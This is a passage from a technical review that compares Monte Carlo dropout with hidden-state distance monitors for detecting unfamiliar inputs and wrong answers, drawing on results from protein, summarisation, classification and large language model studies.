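| HSP82 chaperones | 0.439 | 0.659 | 0.939 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.337 | 0.728 | 0.951 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.741 | 0.919 | 0.639 |
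| HIV proteases | 0.859 | 0.922 | 0.963 |

The activation monitors did better than Rate-In on all eight sets, by 0.20 on average. Choosing the best of five monitors after the test favours them, but is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The monitors used activations averaged over several random passes. Averaging keeps the typical activations but discards the variation between passes, which Rate-In is meant to measure.

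On three sets, Rate-In ranked familiar complexes as more unfamiliar than the new ones. The worst case was the carbonic anhydrases, whose molecules are much smaller and simpler than those in the training data. Simple structures may give predictions that vary little under dropout, much as weakly activating images do, but Graber and colleagues did not test this. They also did not report results for ordinary MC dropout at a fixed rate or for each of the score's three parts, so the failure could come from dropout on this network, the search for rates, or how the score combines its parts.

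### Whether the gain justifies repeated passes

Whether the cosine spreads are worth computing depends on whether the network already runs MC dropout for some other purpose. If it does, they add very little computation. For a layer with 65,536 activations, about the size of an early layer in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the 496 comparisons between 32 passes need about 33 million multiplications. That is roughly 6% of a single pass through the network, and later layers need far fewer. A user with a few labelled unfamiliar examples could then expect a small gain on easy images and a larger one on text. Nguyen and colleagues had this case in mind, and they say they were not aiming for the best possible detector.

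If a network currently runs once per input, its owner could add an activation monitor and keep the single run. Nguyen and colleagues compared their spreads only with output scores from the same dropout passes, so their results do not show an advantage over a monitor. The two studies that did compare against a monitor had opposite results. Latent entropy beat Mahalanobis distance on 120 car images, with the help of labelled anomalies, while Rate-In lost to the activation monitors on every protein set. Rate-In also needs by far the most computation of these methods. With six layers, 20 attempts per layer and five passes per attempt, its search can take 600 passes per input before the final 30.

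Changing how the network is trained can also replace the spreads. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the digit classifier with spectral normalisation, the output scores alone reached an average AUROC of 0.985 with logistic regression and 1,000 examples per group, slightly more than the 0.983 that the ordinary network reached with the spreads. Adding the spreads to the normalised network raised its best average only to 0.986.

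Applying dropout only in a late layer can also reduce the computation a combined method needs. In the segmentation network, DropBlock acts only on the last feature map of the prior net, so only the final step needs 32 repeats. Latent entropy might therefore be practical to compute even if it did no better than a good monitor. With dropout in every layer, a combined method needs the full set of passes, and none of these studies shows that it would outperform a monitor on the same network given the same labelled examples.

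## Both methods in transformer language models

Most of the networks tested so far gave one label or number per input, whereas a language model writes text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Both kinds of detector can run on a transformer, but it is less obvious which activations to monitor, what to compare between dropout passes, and which inputs to call familiar.

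### Tokens, layers and long answers

A transformer starts with one list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds two updates to each list. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running total is the residual stream, and its value after layer l is the token's hidden state at that layer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the step as

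h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + attention update + feed-forward update

For a text of 500 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state produces 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers. The simplest way to reduce them is to choose one layer and average its hidden states over all the tokens. Averaging can hide a short unusual passage. For example, if a unit outputs 0 on 99 tokens and 10 on one, its average is 0.1.

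After the last layer, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is the product

p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.12. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the negative logarithms of the token probabilities and taking the exponential. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11 for an answer of any length. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so an answer may look uncertain only because there are many ways to word it.

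### Which texts count as familiar

A fine-tuned text classifier is a transformer trained further to sort texts into fixed classes. Its training set is limited and its output is a short list of class probabilities, so the earlier methods apply almost unchanged. For example, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) monitors a classifier that separates safe from unsafe text. It averages the second-to-last layer's hidden states over the tokens, then takes the smaller of the Mahalanobis distances from this average to the two classes.

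A general-purpose text generator has learned from much of the web, so it is hard to say what is outside its training data. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that this data is extremely large and usually not public. Even if the data were available, treating all of it as safe would be of little use for monitoring, because the model may perform badly on some of the tasks it contains.

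The designer has to choose a reference set, such as the fine-tuning data for one job or a collection of good answers. An alarm then means a text differs from the reference set, although the model may have seen many texts like it in training.

### Dropout in current models

MC dropout has a more basic problem with large language models, because many of them were trained without dropout. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), the older models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while reports on recent open models such as LLaMA mention no dropout. Developers leave it out because large models usually go through their training data only once and so hardly overfit.

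Liu, Bauer and Manning tested this choice by training BERT and two versions of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also made the models worse. The largest of these models is small by current standards, but the results give developers no reason to bring dropout back.

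Dropout can be switched on in a model that was trained without it, but the spread between passes then has a different meaning. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the weights are trained under random masks so that weights and masks together approximate a posterior. A model trained without dropout has not adapted to the masks, so the spread measures how much its output changes when units are randomly dropped. That may still help to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the Bayesian argument no longer supports it.

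Monte Carlo dropout can severely reduce a transformer's accuracy. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 transformers with 4 to 355 million parameters to judge whether an answer or a continuation of a text was right, then ran 100 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1. Accuracy fell in 10 of the 19 models. The worst affected was a RoBERTa model already specialised in question answering, whose accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.497, about what guessing would achieve.

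These figures probably overstate how much accuracy MC dropout loses. Caiado and Hahsler averaged the accuracy of the individual passes, whereas MC dropout averages the probabilities first, which can cancel some of the errors. Their test set had only 200 items. One model's accuracy also varied between passes with dropout supposedly off, so some random component must have stayed on. They did not test whether the spread between passes detects unfamiliar inputs.

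Researchers still use dropout this way on pretrained transformers. *UAT-LITE* (2026) uses dropout rates of 0.1 for the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens), 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward layers.

### Sampling answers is not MC dropout

Many uncertainty methods for language models also run the model several times, but without dropout. They pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Before softmax, the logits are divided by a setting called temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even and the answers more varied. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always selects the most likely token.

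Liang and colleagues distinguish this variation in the output from the variation in the parameters that dropout produces. Suppose a model asked to name one side of a coin gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each under every dropout mask. Sampled answers will split about evenly, but the mutual information between passes is 0. Now suppose the full network gives heads 0.99, while half the masks give heads 0.99 and the other half give tails 0.99. Nearly all answers sampled from the full network will be heads, although half the thinned networks strongly favor tails.

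A program that samples a new answer under each dropout mask mixes variation from sampling with variation from dropout. To isolate the effect of dropout, it can keep one answer fixed and recalculate that answer's probability under each mask.

Sampled answers must also be compared by meaning, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are worded differently but mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If ten answers use five wordings equally often, the entropy over wordings is 1.61, but if all five wordings mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. Consistent answers may still be wrong. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

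Sampling several answers with dropout can require more computation than sampling them without it. With a prompt of 700 tokens and answers of 200 tokens, one ordinary run processes 900 tokens. To sample five answers without dropout, the program can process the prompt once and reuse its hidden states, so it processes 1,700 tokens. With dropout in every layer, each mask changes the prompt's hidden states, so the program must process the prompt again for each answer, and five answers require 4,500 tokens.

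Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) found that methods that sample five answers added 315–700% to the running time of ordinary text generation, while scores based on hidden-state distances added 5.3–7.6%.

### A direct comparison on a summariser

The most direct test of the two methods on unfamiliar text is in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). The test used PEGASUS, a transformer that writes summaries, fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The unfamiliar texts were articles from other news publishers, stories from Reddit, and conversations from forums and chats.

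A summariser has no classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the averaged hidden states of 10,000 training articles and another to those of their reference summaries. They also tried a relative Mahalanobis distance,

relative distance = distance to the BBC data − distance to general web text

Suppose two inputs both score 900 against the BBC data, but the first scores 950 against web text and the second scores 700. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the BBC data does not distinguish them. Subtracting the web-text score from the BBC score gives relative distances of −50 and 200, so only the second input looks more like general web text than like BBC news.

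The MC dropout score was the average perplexity of 5 or 10 summaries generated with dropout on. The table gives AUROCs for scores computed from the summaries.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, one run | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| MC dropout, 5 passes | 0.496 | 0.768 | 0.970 | 0.937 | 0.944 |
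| MC dropout, 10 passes | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Both Mahalanobis scores beat MC dropout on every dataset. The gap was small on Reddit stories, forum threads and chats, but on CNN and Daily Mail articles MC dropout did no better than chance. Ren and colleagues noticed that the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this may have a high probability under every dropout mask, which would keep the average perplexity low.

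MC dropout improved on the perplexity of a single run in all five cases, and it beat nearest neighbours on Reddit stories and forum threads. But its score was an average rather than a measure of disagreement, so the test doesn't show how well mutual information would have worked.

The Mahalanobis AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail also fell from 0.944 to 0.651 when the monitor used hidden states from the articles instead of the summaries.

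Ren and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict how people rate a summary's quality. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On BBC articles, the correlation with quality was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the relative distance. On familiar and unfamiliar texts combined, it was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for the relative distance. Adding the two scores' ranks gave 0.415. This pattern resembles the one for image classifiers, where output scores were better at finding errors on familiar inputs.

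In a separate test on English–French translation, the relative distance failed to flag legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.389 when computed from the input. The model translated these texts better (quality score 0.781) than held-out texts from its own training source (0.674). Failing to flag them therefore did little harm, even though they came from a different source.

### Misclassified text

Another comparison from 2022 concerns wrong answers on familiar text. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a transformer with 110 million parameters, on four tasks: recognising paraphrases, classifying the sentiment of a sentence, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and identifying names of people, places and organisations.

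The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, which adds up the errors among accepted predictions as the system accepts more of them. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within a column. The dropout and ensemble rows use the top class probability, averaged over passes or networks.

| Method | Paraphrases | Sentiment | Grammar | Names, per token | Names, per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
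| Softmax confidence | 22.32 | 17.93 | 49.48 | 6.08 | 18.81 |
| MC dropout | 14.38 | 14.00 | 42.95 | 6.04 | 15.79 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.01 | 12.13 | 43.73 | 4.16 | 13.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.69 | 13.08 | 41.73 | 10.33 | 17.05 |

Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than MC dropout on the three classification tasks, but by less than the standard deviation over MC dropout's six training runs. MC dropout was better on names, although for single tokens it only matched softmax confidence.

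Both methods clearly improved on softmax confidence in the classification tasks, which they did not do in most of the image tests of error detection. On the paraphrases, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 96.0% when the 20% of cases rated most uncertain by a version of MC dropout were given to a person who always labels them correctly. With a version of Mahalanobis distance with spectral normalisation, it rose to 95.2%. Choosing the 20% at random would have raised it to only 90.7%.

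The gain from MC dropout depended on which dropout layers were active. Vazhentsev and colleagues switched on all of them, because Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues had found in *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (2021) that standard MC dropout did not beat softmax confidence unless every layer was on. Another version chose varied masks for the last dropout layer only and needed less than 0.5% of the extra computation. Without changes to training, this version scored 21.79 on paraphrases and 17.55 on sentiment, hardly better than softmax confidence.

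### Hidden-state distances in larger models

By 2025, researchers were testing distance monitors on larger text generators, but mainly to find wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on eleven summarisation and question-answering datasets. They measured the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting answers in order of their score removes the worst ones first and 0 if it does no better than random rejection.

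Averaging an answer's hidden states before calculating its distance usually gave a ratio near or below zero. Calculating a distance for each token and averaging the distances worked better on nearly all the datasets, especially in the middle layers. Limiting the reference set to good-quality answers raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets.

Keeping only correct answers in the reference set changes what the monitor detects. A typical wrong answer looks familiar when the set also contains wrong answers, but it may lie far from a set of only correct ones and trigger an alarm. The filtered set requires correctness labels, which an ordinary monitor of unfamiliar inputs does not need.

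### Probes trained on labelled examples

A trained probe uses such labels more directly. It is a small classifier that learns to recognise a known problem, such as false statements, from hidden states. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists SAPLMA, a probe trained to tell whether the model internally treats a statement as true, alongside Mahalanobis distance, which also uses hidden states but measures how far they are from those of the training data.

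Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. In the labelled examples, the first is near 1 for true statements and near −1 for false ones, while the second stays between −1 and 1. A probe can learn to use only the first number, in which case it will label the state (1, 50) as true, although nothing like it occurred in training. A Mahalanobis monitor fitted to all the examples will flag that state but accept (−1, 0), which the probe correctly labels as false.

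Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how well such methods work on new tasks. Their own method feeds relative distances from all layers into a linear regression trained on answer quality, then combines the result with the answer's probability, which needs no training. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 with training data from either the same task or only other tasks.

| Task | Answer probability | SAPLMA, same task | SAPLMA, other tasks | Distances and probability, same task | Distances and probability, other tasks |
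|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.129 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.091 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.481 | −0.097 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

The probe lost most of its value on new tasks, while the combined method transferred much better. Adding the distances helped on the science questions and exams, but on the medical questions and misconceptions the combined method did no better than answer probability alone. A few hundred labelled answers were enough for most datasets, and thousands improved the results only slightly.

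The probe also failed at detecting false claims in long texts written by Mistral 7B. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.489, the distance method 0.647, and a score based on token probabilities 0.716. Combining the last two gave 0.750.

### The missing test on a large model

No published study appears to compare MC dropout with a hidden-state monitor on a recent large language model. Vazhentsev and colleagues omitted MC dropout from their 2025 tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores on two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, but the groups of methods it describes include sampled answers and Mahalanobis distances, not dropout.

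Their target was hallucination, which they divided into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations lack support in the text supplied to the model, and extrinsic ones lack support in what the model should know from its training. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely between tasks and models and was often weak. Even a comparison that included dropout would therefore need to test several tasks, and to use a separate set of unfamiliar inputs to show which method detects them better.
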